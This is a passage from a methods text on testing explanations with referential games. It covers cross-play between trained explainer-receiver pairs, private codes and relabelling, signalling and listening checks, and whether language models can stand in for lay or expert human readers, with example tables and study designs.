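A large gap does not show how deeply two codes differ. If one pair uses A for "approve" and B for "refuse", and another pair does the reverse, strangers fail every time, but swapping the two symbols makes them perfect. *Relabelling* tests for this. Researchers look for the translation between symbols that best reconciles two codes, apply it, and measure how much of the gap closes:

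recovery = (relabelled cross-play − cross-play) / (self-play − cross-play)

Researchers should find the translation on one set of items and test it on another, because a search over many translations will find one that fits by chance.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ran this test on a task much like the drone example. A simulated aircraft saw which of four sectors held a goal and could send one of four symbols at each step to a vehicle that had to drive there. They trained 25 pairs from different random starts, then tested all 600 combinations of an aircraft and a vehicle that had not trained together. Vehicles succeeded 98.0 percent of the time with their own partners and 14.4 percent with strangers. A hand-written controller that received no messages succeeded 24.2 percent of the time, so a vehicle would have done better following a sensible fixed plan than acting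 on a stranger's signals.

The best relabelling recovered 17.3 percent of the gap, which would raise cross-play only to about 29 percent. With 95 percent confidence, at least 77 percent of the gap remained. Some of the recovery was spurious, since a shuffled control, which should have destroyed any real correspondence between the codes, recovered 8.6 percent.

The codes probably differed in what they described as well as in their symbols. Chauhan and Bera found that the symbols depended on both the sector and the direction the vehicle had to steer. If one sender mostly names places and another mostly gives steering instructions, substituting symbols will not turn one code into the other. Following their theory, Chauhan and Bera also tried a separate translation for each phase of the task, which did slightly worse than a single translation. Two of the four phases contained fewer than ten steps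 on average, too few to estimate a translation, so the experiment was a poor test of the theory.

Researchers can't relabel an ordinary explanation symbol by symbol, but many explanations depend on conventions that a short key can explain. For example, a chart might use red for features that favour approval, although most readers associate red with refusal. If newcomers given a legend understand the chart as well as practised readers do, they lacked only the convention. If they still do worse, the explainer may be describing something they would not think to look for.

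### Practice with many partners

An agent that trains with only one partner is under no pressure to avoid a private code. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, tested whether having more partners would prevent one. Agents described images to each other with line drawings, and the receiver picked the right image out of ten. The sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same kind of thing, so copying exact details helped little. Sixteen groups trained separately until each reached a set success rate among its own members, and were then tested on drawings from the other groups.

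| Images | Agents per group | Success within groups (%) | Success between groups (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 95 | 22.9 | 72 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 95 | 89.8 | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1 | 60 | 15.7 | 44 |
| Small photographs | 64 | 60 | 46.0 | 14 |

In a group of one, an agent draws for itself. As groups grew, the drawings within a group became more varied, while those from different groups became more alike and closer to the images. Agents whose drawings looked more like the images also communicated better with partners they were not trained with. Larger groups may help less when the code is arbitrary, because symbols like the four in the vehicle task cannot resemble what they represent the way drawings can.

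Success between groups rose far more slowly when only one side varied, with one receiver training with many senders or one sender with many receivers. This suggests that a set of explainers tuned with feedback from a single reader may suit only that reader.

Even the drawings from the largest groups looked highly abstract to the human eye. The agents all had the same type of neural network and saw the same kinds of images, which may have given them enough common ground to understand drawings that a person might not. Good cross-play among machines is therefore weak evidence that people will understand the messages.

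Cope and Schoots (2021) used another remedy in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*. In each round, a "teacher" first went through every possible observation, sending a symbol for each while the "student" saw the same observation. The teacher then used those symbols to report something the student could not see. Cope and Schoots randomly reassigned the symbols between rounds, so the agents could not rely on a fixed code and had to learn to establish a new one. This improved their success with strangers. An explainer can similarly start with a few solved examples, but these become part of the message, so every receiver should get them.

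### Checking each side separately

Cross-play shows that a pair of strangers has failed but not what either of them did. Cope and Schoots describe two further checks, which they take from work by Lowe and colleagues in 2019. *Positive signalling* means that the sender's messages depend statistically on what the sender saw or did. *Positive listening* means that the receiver behaves differently because of the message. If π(o, m) is what the receiver does after observing *o* and receiving message *m*, the simplest version of the second check is:

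π(o, m) ≠ π(o, m∅)

where m∅ is silence. Cope and Schoots also propose a stricter version that replaces the message with other possible messages and counts how many of them change the receiver's behaviour.

Both checks are easy to apply to explanations. To check signalling, researchers collect messages about items on which the target gave different outputs and test whether the messages differ systematically. An explainer that writes "several factors contributed to this decision" about every loan application fails this check. To check listening, researchers ask the receiver the same question with the real message, with no message, and with a message about another item, then count how many answers change.

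The listening check differs from the no-explanation control described earlier, which compares accuracy. If the messages lead a receiver to correct ten answers and get ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the receiver was clearly listening.

Passing one check does not show that agents would pass the other. Cope and Schoots report that agents sometimes learn to signal without learning to listen. Two agents can also pass both checks and still fail to communicate. In the invented matrix, sender 1 uses a different symbol for each direction and receiver 3 responds to every symbol, yet they never succeed, because they attach different meanings to the symbols.

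Researchers can also replace one partner with a competent one. In a harder task, Chauhan and Bera had two robot arms move an object to a target that only one of them could see. Pairs that learned their own code succeeded 56.2 percent of the time, little better than the 49.4 percent success rate of pairs that could not communicate. Pairs with a ready-made code of the same size reached 93.6 percent. Chauhan and Bera then paired receivers that had learned the ready-made code with senders that had not yet learned to signal, and these pairs reached 85.7 percent. The senders could evidently learn a useful code from a receiver that already knew one, so the original pairs probably struggled because both partners had to start from nothing. How much of the improvement came from the receivers' knowledge of the code is less certain, because the new pairs also inherited trained movements and had twice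 as much training overall.

### An explainer that trained with its reader

Treviso and Martins applied this kind of game to explanations in 2020. Besides erasure and the gradient method, they tested *top-k softmax*, which selects the words with the highest attention weights in the classifier, and an explainer trained jointly with its machine reader to choose words. They measured the communication success rate with machine readers and people.

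| Explainer | Film reviews: people | Film reviews: machine | SNLI: people | SNLI: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 89.25 | 94.00 | 72.50 | 73.50 |
| Gradient | 73.50 | 84.50 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Top-k softmax | 89.25 | 93.00 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Jointly trained | 96.75 | 98.50 | 58.00 | 93.50 |

On film reviews, the jointly trained explainer was the best for both machine and human readers, and it used fewer than three words per review on average, while the others used five. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, it was the best explainer for its machine partner but the worst for people. The difference between its two readers was 35.5 points, more than five times the difference for any other explainer.

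The same arithmetic as for the MedCalc-Bench table gives the following shares of the variation, which Treviso and Martins did not calculate:

| Scores | Explainer (%) | Receiver (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82 | 13 | 5 |
| SNLI | 7 | 40 | 53 |
| SNLI without the jointly trained explainer | 46 | 40 | 14 |

The jointly trained explainer produces most of the SNLI interaction. Without it, the interaction's share of the total sum of squares falls from 53 to 14 percent, and the total falls from 712 to 62. This explainer also has the highest average of the four over the two SNLI readers, 75.75 percent, so a researcher who looked only at main effects would recommend the explainer that people understood worst.

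People do not seem to have ignored the jointly trained explainer's words. They chose the correct SNLI label (not necessarily the classifier's label) on 83.5 percent of pairs with erasure's words but on only 70 percent with the jointly trained explainer's. If they had relied on the hypothesis alone, the choice of words would have made no difference. The jointly trained explainer's words either misled them or left out what they needed, but the study can't distinguish the two because it did not include a no-message condition for people.

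The contrast between the tasks fits the idea of a private code. In a film review, the classifier, the machine reader and a person already use words such as "brilliant" in roughly the same way. How one sentence relates to another is much harder to convey in three words, so giving words a special meaning would have helped more. Treviso and Martins took precautions against such codes, including the ban on very common words, but these may not have been enough.

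This reading is limited because only two people judged the messages, on 200 items per task. The unusual gap on SNLI exceeds the next largest by 29 points, almost five times the standard error from sampling items, so the choice of items can't explain it. But two people are too few to show how much readers vary.

The second flaw is that the only machine reader tested with each explainer was the one trained with it, while the human readers were new to every explainer. People may have failed with the jointly trained explainer because they are human or because they had never practised with it. The missing test, which would be easy to run, is to swap the machine readers, giving the jointly trained explainer's words to the reader that learned from erasure, and erasure's words to the jointly trained reader. This would show whether a machine also fails to understand an explainer it was not trained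 with. If so, the human readers' lack of machine-like skills would probably not be the main problem.

### Language models are not complete strangers

The MedCalc-Bench table shows no gap like the joint explainer's 35.5 points or the 83.6 points in the vehicle task. On average, the five models answered 32.0 percent of the problems correctly with their own reasoning and 32.6 percent with another model's. The self-play premium is thus −0.6 points, with a standard error of about 2, so it could plausibly lie between −5 and +4 points. On Instruction Induction the premium is −2.6 points, almost all of it due to OpenThinker's single low score with its own reasoning.

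*Reasoning that Travels* reports a similar result. The four weaker receivers solved between 16 and 46 percent of the AIME problems unaided. When given a stronger model's complete chain of thought, they came within 0.2 points of that model's own score on average. The gap was 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic. Some of this improvement is copying, since complete chains usually state the answer, but copying still requires the receiver to find and recognize the answer in another model's text.

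The likely reason is that language models learn from much of the same text, in which the meanings of words are already settled, so they have little need to invent a code. Two models may also be more closely related than their names suggest. Four of the five in the MedCalc-Bench table are based on Qwen models, so 12 of the 20 cross-play cells pair two Qwen-based models. A better test would use models from different developers.

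These accuracies also don't rule out a premium in decoding, because when a model's reasoning leads to a wrong answer, that model might follow it more often than other models do. To measure this, researchers should calculate the premium from how often the receiver's answer matches the explainer's.

Further training could make a model's reasoning harder for other models to understand. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* found no sign of this after reinforcement learning on MedCalc-Bench. The researchers gave two small models' reasoning to five other models and measured how often the five agreed with one another. After the training, agreement rose from 11 to 39 percent with the first model's reasoning and from 25 to 46 percent with the second's. The receivers' accuracy stayed at about 30 percent with the first and rose from 25 to 44 percent with the second. But the two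 models were trained to solve problems, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer rewards an explainer for being understood by one particular receiver, as Treviso and Martins did.

Language models can also develop a code without changes to their weights. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, had two models from different providers play a signalling game. The sender described meaningless strings of letters, such as "zjvx", using only two symbols, and the receiver picked the string from a list. After each round, both were told only whether the choice was right, and software rewrote their prompts to improve the score. In successful runs, the models developed a code that also worked for strings they had never used, but many runs of a harder version failed.

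An explainer whose prompt has gone through this process with one receiver counts as a trained partner, even if both are ordinary commercial models. Unlike the codes in neural networks, the agreed rules are in the prompts as readable text, so researchers can give them to a new partner and see whether that restores communication. Anand and colleagues also warn that a code between two copies of one model may depend on what the copies have in common, which is a reason not to use a copy of the explainer as the only receiver.

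Even people who speak the same language don't share every association. White, Pandey and Pan (2024), in *Communicate to Play*, give the example of a British speaker who calls the back of a car the "boot", which an American may take for a shoe. They studied Codenames Duet, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on a board it refers to. Using records of 794 human games, they trained simulated guessers, each on players from one social group, and measured how often each made the same guesses as new players from its group. They compared this with how often a guesser trained on players outside the group did so.

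| Players whose guesses the model predicts | Trained on the same group (%) | Trained on other players (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59.9 | 50.7 |
| High school or associate degree | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| United States | 61.5 | 56.1 |
| Under 30 | 57.5 | 58.5 |

The advantage of training on the same group averages 3 points across all 15 groups and is slightly negative in four of them. People from different groups never played each other, and the test data came from a small part of the games. Even so, familiarity seems to matter much less among people with a common language than among agents that invent their symbols, though it can still add several points. A study of explanations might compare hospital staff with software engineers, who use words such as "positive" and "sensitivity" differently.

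### Successful misunderstandings

Low cross-play scores can reveal a private code, but a high score with one partner does not show that the two understand each other in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), two agents in separate rooms took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green light, and the receiver had to open or close a switch. Both learned whether they had earned the reward, but the sender never saw what the receiver did, and neither knew the rule connecting lights to switches.

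Suppose that red requires the switch to be closed and green requires it to be open. The agents could use a signal X as follows:

| | Sends X after seeing | On receiving X |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | red | opens the switch |
| Agent 2 | green | closes the switch |

When agent 1 sees red and sends X, agent 2 correctly closes the switch. When agent 2 sees green and sends X, agent 1 correctly opens it. The two agents never fail, although they interpret X in opposite ways. Agent 1 would have opened the switch if it had received its own signal.

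Across 1,000 repetitions, pairs learned to earn the full reward, but the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver in only 49 percent of rounds. In about 40 percent of the repetitions the two almost always agreed on the meaning, and in another 40 percent they almost never did. The misunderstanding mattered once a third agent joined, and the groups of three averaged only 80 percent of the full reward after another 10,000 rounds. In the example, the third agent would need to close the switch when agent 1 sends X and open it when agent 2 sends X.

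When all three agents interacted from the beginning, the receiver's action matched the sender's intention in 98 percent of rounds, and the group later adapted to a fourth agent. The problem remained when two of the three agents never interacted. Kondylidis and colleagues deliberately chose a case that is extreme because most explainers and receivers can at least see the same item.

Explanations can produce the same kind of accidental success. Suppose a bank's model refuses very young applicants, and its explainer highlights the word "age" for each refusal. A receiver who can't see the applicant's age assumes that the model rejects old people, predicts "refused" and is right every time. Adding more such applications would make this false interpretation look better supported, but asking what the model would decide about a seventy-year-old would expose it. Researchers can also ask the receiver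 to explain the decision to a third person who doesn't see the original message. If this person makes the wrong prediction about the seventy-year-old, the receiver may have passed on a false interpretation.

### Running the test

The procedure below is for explainers that have adapted to a receiver, whether through training, prompt optimization or repeated feedback.

1. Train at least three pairs of explainers and receivers, and preferably more. With two pairs, the difference between partners and strangers is the only interaction in the table, so researchers can't tell it apart from an ordinary good match. Repeat each training method from several random starts, because one run may produce an unusual code.
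2. Stop all training and fix the prompts. A receiver that continues to learn during the test gradually ceases to be a stranger.
3. Collect messages from every explainer about the same new items, and give them to every receiver. Five pairs produce 25 combinations, of which 20 are cross-play.
4. Add receivers that have trained with none of the explainers, such as a language model from another developer and a group of people. Add a no-message condition for every receiver.
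5. Report self-play and cross-play separately, and show the whole matrix. Sender 1 with receiver 2 can score differently from sender 2 with receiver 1, so both belong in it.
6. If the gap is large, run the signalling and listening checks, then try relabelling or a key, with a shuffled version as a control.

The diagonal needs its own term in the analysis. Otherwise the advantage of familiar partners inflates the general interaction, and an explainer tested with its partner and only a few strangers gets an undeserved boost to its main effect. In R, researchers can add a variable called `partner`, which is 1 for pairs that trained together and 0 for all others:

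```
glmer(correct ~ explainer + receiver + partner
      + (1 | explainer:receiver) + (1 | item) + (1 | message),
      family = binomial)
```

The coefficient of `partner` is the self-play premium in log-odds, and the `explainer:receiver` term captures any other effects specific to particular explainer-receiver pairs. To predict how well an explainer will do with new readers, researchers should use only the cross-play cells and compare explainers on receivers that none of them trained with.

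| Pattern in the matrix | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained partners score high and strangers low | Each pair has its own code. | Relabelling or a key |
| All pairs score high | The explainers share a convention, or receivers can guess the answers. | The no-message condition |
| One explainer scores low with everyone, including its partner | Its messages lack the information, or it was never able to teach its partner. | Positive signalling |
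| One explainer scores low with everyone except its partner | It has a private code, while the others understand each other. | A key to its code |
| One receiver scores low with everyone except its partner | It has learned only its partner's habits. | Messages from explainers that nobody trained with |
| Strangers score below their own no-message baseline | They follow the messages but misread them. | Positive listening, then relabelling |
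| Unfamiliar machines score high and people low | The machines share a convention or a skill that people lack. | People who have practised with the messages |

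## Comparing lay people, experts and language models as receivers

Messages that work for unfamiliar machines can fail with people. Many researchers still test explanations only on language models, because models are cheap and quick. A crossed study can check whether the results also hold for people by including the type of receiver as a factor.

Lay people belong in a study when they will have to use the explanations, as applicants do when a bank refuses them a loan. Experts show what a message can achieve with a reader who already has the background knowledge. Language models can read every message and do so again whenever the explainers change. A study needs to define whether its experts know the subject, machine learning or both. An "expert" could be a radiologist who has never seen an attribution map, or an engineer who designs such maps but can't read a scan.

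### A constant gap and a reversal

Suppose lay people and two language models read the same messages from three explainers. The invented figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Explainer | Lay people | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 55 | 75 | 70 |
| G | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| H | 71 | 91 | 62 |
| Mean | 62 | 82 | 66 |

Model 1 scores 20 points above lay people with every explainer, so there is no interaction between these two receivers and the explainers. A developer who tested only Model 1 would correctly choose H and would know that H beats F by 16 points. Model 2 is a worse substitute, even though its average is only 4 points from that of lay people, because it ranks the explainers in the opposite order. A developer who relied on it would choose F, and 55 percent of lay people's predictions would be correct instead of 71 percent.

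A substitute can also rank the explainers in the right order without showing how much better the best one is. Even Model 1 would mislead a regulator who required 70 percent of lay predictions to be correct, since F passes with the model and fails with people. In a real example of a reversal, Treviso and Martins' jointly trained explainer was the best for its machine reader on SNLI and the worst for people.

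### Quiz players with a computer teammate

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) is an early comparison of experts and novices. Its participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the question appears word by word and the clues become easier. Players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Each player had a computer teammate that suggested answers and could show three aids: its ten best guesses with scores, highlights on the important words of the question, and "evidence", meaning extracts from the training texts behind its top guess.

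The aids could appear in any combination, making eight conditions, and each player's condition changed at random from question to question. The analysis covered 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices recruited online, who answered 600. The most useful single aid was highlighting for experts and evidence for novices. Experts benefited further from seeing both, but novices did not.

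The aids also led novices to answer about as early as experts, though less accurately. Without the aids, novices waited much longer than experts. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much. Experts sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one case the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, but its evidence mentioned a preface that "was not actually by him", and three experts rejected the guess.

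The reversal is plausible but not well established. Experts competed against one another while novices played alone, so time pressure could explain why experts preferred highlighting, which they could take in without looking away from the question. The novices gave 600 answers, or only about 75 per condition, so the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, before any adjustment for players and questions. The analysis also used a separate regression for each group, so it did not test the interaction directly. Finally, the study measured whether players answered the quiz question correctly, not whether they could predict the computer's answer.

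### People and models predicting the same model

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked whether a model could replace people in a prediction test. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should infer that it would also say penguins can fly. Readers could also reply that the explanation did not settle the new question. The study compared their judgements using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance:

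κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the preferred of two replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is a low standard on the second task, where people hardly agreed. The people had also passed an entrance test and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, so their judgments may have been more uniform than those of ordinary readers.

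Two classes of receiver can agree well on individual answers and still rank the explainers in opposite orders, because their disagreements may be concentrated on one explainer's messages. Chen and colleagues then used people as the readers for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the other task, so their results do not show whether people and GPT-4 would rank the explainers alike on the same task.

*ALMANACS* (2023) is a benchmark that uses only automated readers. None of the four explanation methods tested improved the readers' predictions, on average, over the no-explanation control. Without human readers, the benchmark could not show whether people would have done better, and the paper calls human evaluation the gold standard.

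*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people and language models as readers of GPT-4's explanations. Readers predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions, with and without its explanation. The 28 human readers were student volunteers. Most used language models regularly, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. The model readers were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1.

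The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With 700 predictions in each condition, chance could shift that 2-point gain by about 5 points either way. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Averaged across the explanations of three models, accuracy rose by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1.

Much of this contrast comes from the scoring. The models could decline to answer, which counted as wrong, while the volunteers had to guess. The following averages, calculated from Hong and Roth's detailed results, are for GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's chains of thought.

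| Measure | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 52.1 | 85.2 | 33.1 |
| Correct, with refusals counted as wrong | 43.9 | 73.9 | 30.0 |
| Correct among questions answered | 84.3 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Correct, if half of the refusals had been lucky guesses | 67.9 | 81.3 | 13.4 |

The explanations mainly made the model willing to answer. If it had been forced to guess, as the volunteers were, its gain would probably have been closer to 13 points than 30. That is still well above the volunteers' gain of 2 points, though they saw only a subset of the questions. On that subset, people and the model judge gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

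### Clues that people wrote for people

Language models can also fail on messages that people find easy. In the board game Concept, one player conveys a word or phrase by pointing to clues on a fixed list. The clues for the Eiffel Tower, for example, might be "building", "metal" and a flag in blue, white and red. In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) collected 1,103 English rounds from an online games site and gave the human players' clues to seven language models. The models found the answer in 27 to 35 percent of rounds, compared with 92 percent for people.

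The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the models had only ten guesses, while the people had no such limit and a round could have several human guessers. But people solved 63 percent of rounds within ten guesses, and the best model solved little more than half as many. The models often repeated a wrong answer even though the prompt listed it, or named something that was not a building when the first clue was "building". They did worse in another version, where they received the clues in stages along with the people's wrong guesses.

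The models' successes correlated only weakly with people's across rounds, at between 0.05 and 0.14. This is partly because their success rates differed. When people solve 92 percent of rounds and a model solves 28 percent, the correlation can't exceed about 0.19, because most of the model's failures must fall on rounds that people solved. The highest correlation, 0.14, was therefore closer to its limit than it looks. Different models also succeeded on largely different rounds, which this limit doesn't explain because their success rates were similar.

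Developers who tested these clues only on models would have rejected most of them, although people could use them. But all the clues came from people, so the study shows a gap between classes of receiver, not an interaction between explainer and receiver. Models might do much better with clues chosen by another model. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have improved.

### Why the classes differ

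Some of the differences come from what readers already know about the subject. The explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them, but only to a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may lack or contradict such a belief. They told their human readers to rely on ordinary human knowledge for anything the explanation did not cover. Another study might give every receiver the missing facts, to compare how they use the explanation itself.

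A receiver may know the subject well and still not know which mistakes a particular classifier makes. Poché and colleagues found that the language models in their study gave the correct label for IMDB film reviews nearly every time, whether or not the classifier had. Telling the models to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Hong and Roth similarly told people to guess the robot's answer and ignore their own opinion. The same instruction may therefore affect people and language models differently.

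A model reader may also share training data with the explainer, or be the same model. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, explanations and follow-up cases, then served as the automatic annotator whose judgements the study compared with people's. Such an annotator could recognize habits of wording that a person would miss. The results of Chen and colleagues give only a rough idea of how much this matters. Predictions were more accurate with GPT-4's explanations than with GPT-3's, by 6.5 points when GPT-4 was the reader and by 5.5 points when people were. The difference is small, but GPT-4 and the people worked on different tasks.

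Models are unusually sensitive to the form of the question. When Poché and colleagues rearranged their prompt, scores rose significantly for eight of ten types of prompt, although the ranking of the types stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.87). The response format can have a larger effect. In *Can MLLMs Decode the Creative Leap?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to recover Chinese idioms from pictures that hinted at them. GPT-5.5 recovered 35.7 percent when it had to produce the idiom and 87.3 percent when it could choose from four. Qwen3.5-9B ranked fifth with open answers but last with four options, scoring 22.2 percent, slightly below the rate expected from guessing. The order of the options matters too, as it did in Anand's comparisons.

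People have limited time and attention, so a long explanation may fail because they stop reading. They may also think they have understood when they have not. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer. Models don't get bored, but the repeated wrong guesses in Concept show that a model may not use the information in its prompt.

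### Repeated calls are not more readers

Two lay people given the same message differ in schooling, vocabulary and patience, whereas repeated calls to a language model all test the same receiver.

Suppose readers differ in how well each explainer suits them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. When researchers compare two explainers, this adds a standard error of

√(2 × 10² / n)

where *n* is the number of different readers. With 24 lay readers it is 2.9 points. With three models it is 8.2, and with one model it is 14.1, whether the researchers call it once or a thousand times. This term matters only for claims about language models in general.

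Three models may not be three independent readers. Poché and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 agreed on about 85 percent of their predictions. If two readers each predicted a target correctly 70 percent of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on at most 58 percent of items. The models therefore seem to have largely made the same mistakes, probably because they solved the classification task in the same way. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern of small gains from explanations, so a panel without it would have overstated how much model readers agree.

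A model asked to answer as a nurse, a teacher and a pensioner draws on the same underlying knowledge each time. Researchers should therefore count these personas as different prompts, rather than as separate receivers, until they have compared them with real nurses, teachers and pensioners.

### What model readers are good for

With language models as receivers, researchers can test every explainer-receiver pair in a large study overnight and repeat the whole study after changing one explainer. They can also run controls that people would find tedious, such as shuffled messages for every item.

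Model readers sometimes agree well on large differences between kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini judged six kinds, and DeepSeek-R1 repeated the test for Llama's explanations. Chains of thought gave the largest gain with both judges (24.0 and 17.9 points), and showing the most influential sentence worked best among the attribution formats. Using a language model to rewrite the attribution output in smoother prose helped very little with either judge.

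People might find a fluent sentence easier to follow than a mechanical template, but agreement between two model judges cannot show whether they do. Results can also differ between model receivers. When the researchers trained small models on the explanations instead of showing them to a judge, the gains from attribution templates correlated weakly or negatively with the judge's gains, though this comparison covered only three target models.

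Language models are most useful as receivers for finding faulty items, detecting leaked answers and discarding explainers that do very badly. Choosing between two good explainers for human use requires evidence from people, or evidence that a model ranks such explainers in the same order as people do.

### Running a mixed panel

To obtain that evidence, researchers need an *overlap set*, a collection of messages that all classes read.

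1. Define each class, including its knowledge of the subject and of machine learning. Choose at least three models from different developers, and record their versions and prompts.
2. Draw the overlap set from every explainer and every kind of item, and include many of the target's errors. Leave out items that nearly everyone in a class gets right or wrong in the pilot.
3. Give all classes the same background text, question and answer options. Either everyone may decline to answer or nobody may. Everyone should make predictions, because ratings of clarity can't be compared with them.
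4. Assign people by rotation, and let each model read the whole set several times in separate conversations.
5. Estimate the variation separately for each class. For people, this means variation between readers and in how explainers suit them. For models, separate the variation between models from the variation between calls. One pooled figure would make people look too uniform or models too varied.
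6. Compare the gaps between explainers in each class, with confidence intervals. A matching order is weak evidence when there are few explainers, since two random rankings of three explainers agree completely one time in six.
7. Check whether the same messages fail. Split the lay readers at random into two halves, calculate each message's score in both, and correlate them. If the halves correlate at 0.60 and a model correlates with them at 0.55, the model predicts people's failures almost as well as other people do.

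Before collecting data, researchers should write down their criteria for accepting a model as a replacement for people. For example, they might require the gap between any two explainers to differ by less than 10 points when measured with the model instead of people, with the whole 95 percent confidence interval for that difference inside the limit. They might also require the model's correlation with people in step 7 to reach 90 percent of the correlation between the two halves.

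Such a rule needs a fair number of people. Suppose single judgements have a standard deviation of 45 points, as before, and the model answers so consistently that its chance variation is negligible. The comparison of gaps then has a standard error of √(2 × 2,025 / n), where *n* is the number of lay judgements per explainer. With 24 readers and 240 judgements, the interval extends 8 points either way, so the model passes only if the observed difference is below 2 points. With 65 readers, the interval extends 5 points either way, so the model passes with a difference of up to 5 points. Messages that suit one class better than the other would widen both intervals. A single small study is therefore cheaper to run with people, and validating a model is worthwhile only when many similar studies will follow.

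A model that fails the test can still help if researchers correct its scores. For each explainer, they take the model's average over all messages and add the difference between people and the model on the overlap set:

estimate for people = model (all messages) + people (overlap) − model (overlap)

If a model scores 70 percent on all of F's messages, and on the overlap set it scores 72 percent while people score 57, subtracting the 15-point gap from 70 gives an estimate of 55 percent for people on all of F's messages. Each explainer gets its own correction, so the method works even when the model ranks the explainers in the wrong order. But the estimate is more precise than the people's overlap scores alone only if the model and people tend to fail on the same messages. When their scores vary equally from message to message, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5. Below that, the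 correction adds more uncertainty than it removes.

Approval of a model reader should apply only to the task, the kind of explainer and the model version tested. Results from attribution templates don't show how people will read chains of thought, and a developer's update can change a model without changing its name. Giving a small set of the same items to both people and the model in every later study lets researchers notice when their responses no longer match.

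## From an effect to the cause of a failure

The effects and variance shares from a crossed study depend on who took part, so the largest share does not necessarily identify the cause of a particular failure. Even if explainers account for most of the variation in scores, the explanation may not be at fault in that case. To find the cause, researchers need further tests on the message and the readers involved.

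### One failing pair in two panels

Suppose explainer A describes a bank's loan decisions in banking terms, and lay readers predict only 50 percent of the decisions correctly. Two research teams include explainer A and the lay readers in their panels. Team 1 adds explainer J, which uses everyday words, and a group of students who know as little about banking as the lay readers. Team 2 adds explainer K, which uses the same banking terms as A, and a group of loan officers. All scores are invented and show the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

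| Panel | Explainer | Lay readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A | 50 | 54 (students) |
| Team 1 | J | 80 | 84 (students) |
| Team 2 | A | 50 | 80 (loan officers) |
| Team 2 | K | 54 | 84 (loan officers) |

For team 1, the explainers' means are 15 points above and below the grand mean and the readers' means only 2, so the sums of squares are 900 and 16. The explainers account for 98 percent of the variation. For team 2 the figures are reversed, so the readers account for 98 percent. Neither panel shows an interaction between explainer and reader.

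Yet both teams have observed the same failure, which occurs because A uses terms that lay readers don't know. It appeared as an explainer effect in Team 1's study, which varied the wording but hardly varied the readers' knowledge, and as a reader effect in Team 2's, which varied the readers' knowledge but kept the wording the same. If a third team paired A and J with lay readers and loan officers, and the officers scored 84 with J, the shares would be 39 percent for explainers, 39 for readers and 23 for the interaction.

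### Faults that everyone shares

A defect in every explainer adds nothing to the explainer component. Suppose all the explainers in a study work from a file that omits the applicants' existing loans, and this costs every pair 15 points. The scores become

Y(e, r) = (μ − 15) + E(e) + R(r) + ER(e, r)

The explainer component could be zero even if every explanation in the study is bad, because equally bad explanations change only the grand mean. To detect this, researchers have to compare the overall level of understanding with something outside the panel, such as the level reached with a carefully written explanation that has worked before.

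Lie detection has the same problem on the receivers' side. Judges do little better than guessing, and they barely differ in skill. They may all look for the same wrong signs, or liars may give too little away for anyone to detect, and the variance between judges would be tiny in either case.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used Egon Brunswik's *lens model* to decide between these explanations. In this model, people judge from cues, such as how detailed a statement is. Researchers measure how strongly each cue correlates with lying and with being judged a liar. Liars give somewhat fewer details (−.20), and judges suspect people who give few details (−.37), so judges use this cue in the right direction.

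With several cues, one regression predicts from them who is lying, and another predicts from the same cues whom the judges will suspect. If the errors of the two regressions are unrelated, accuracy is a product of three factors:

r = R_lie × R_judge × G

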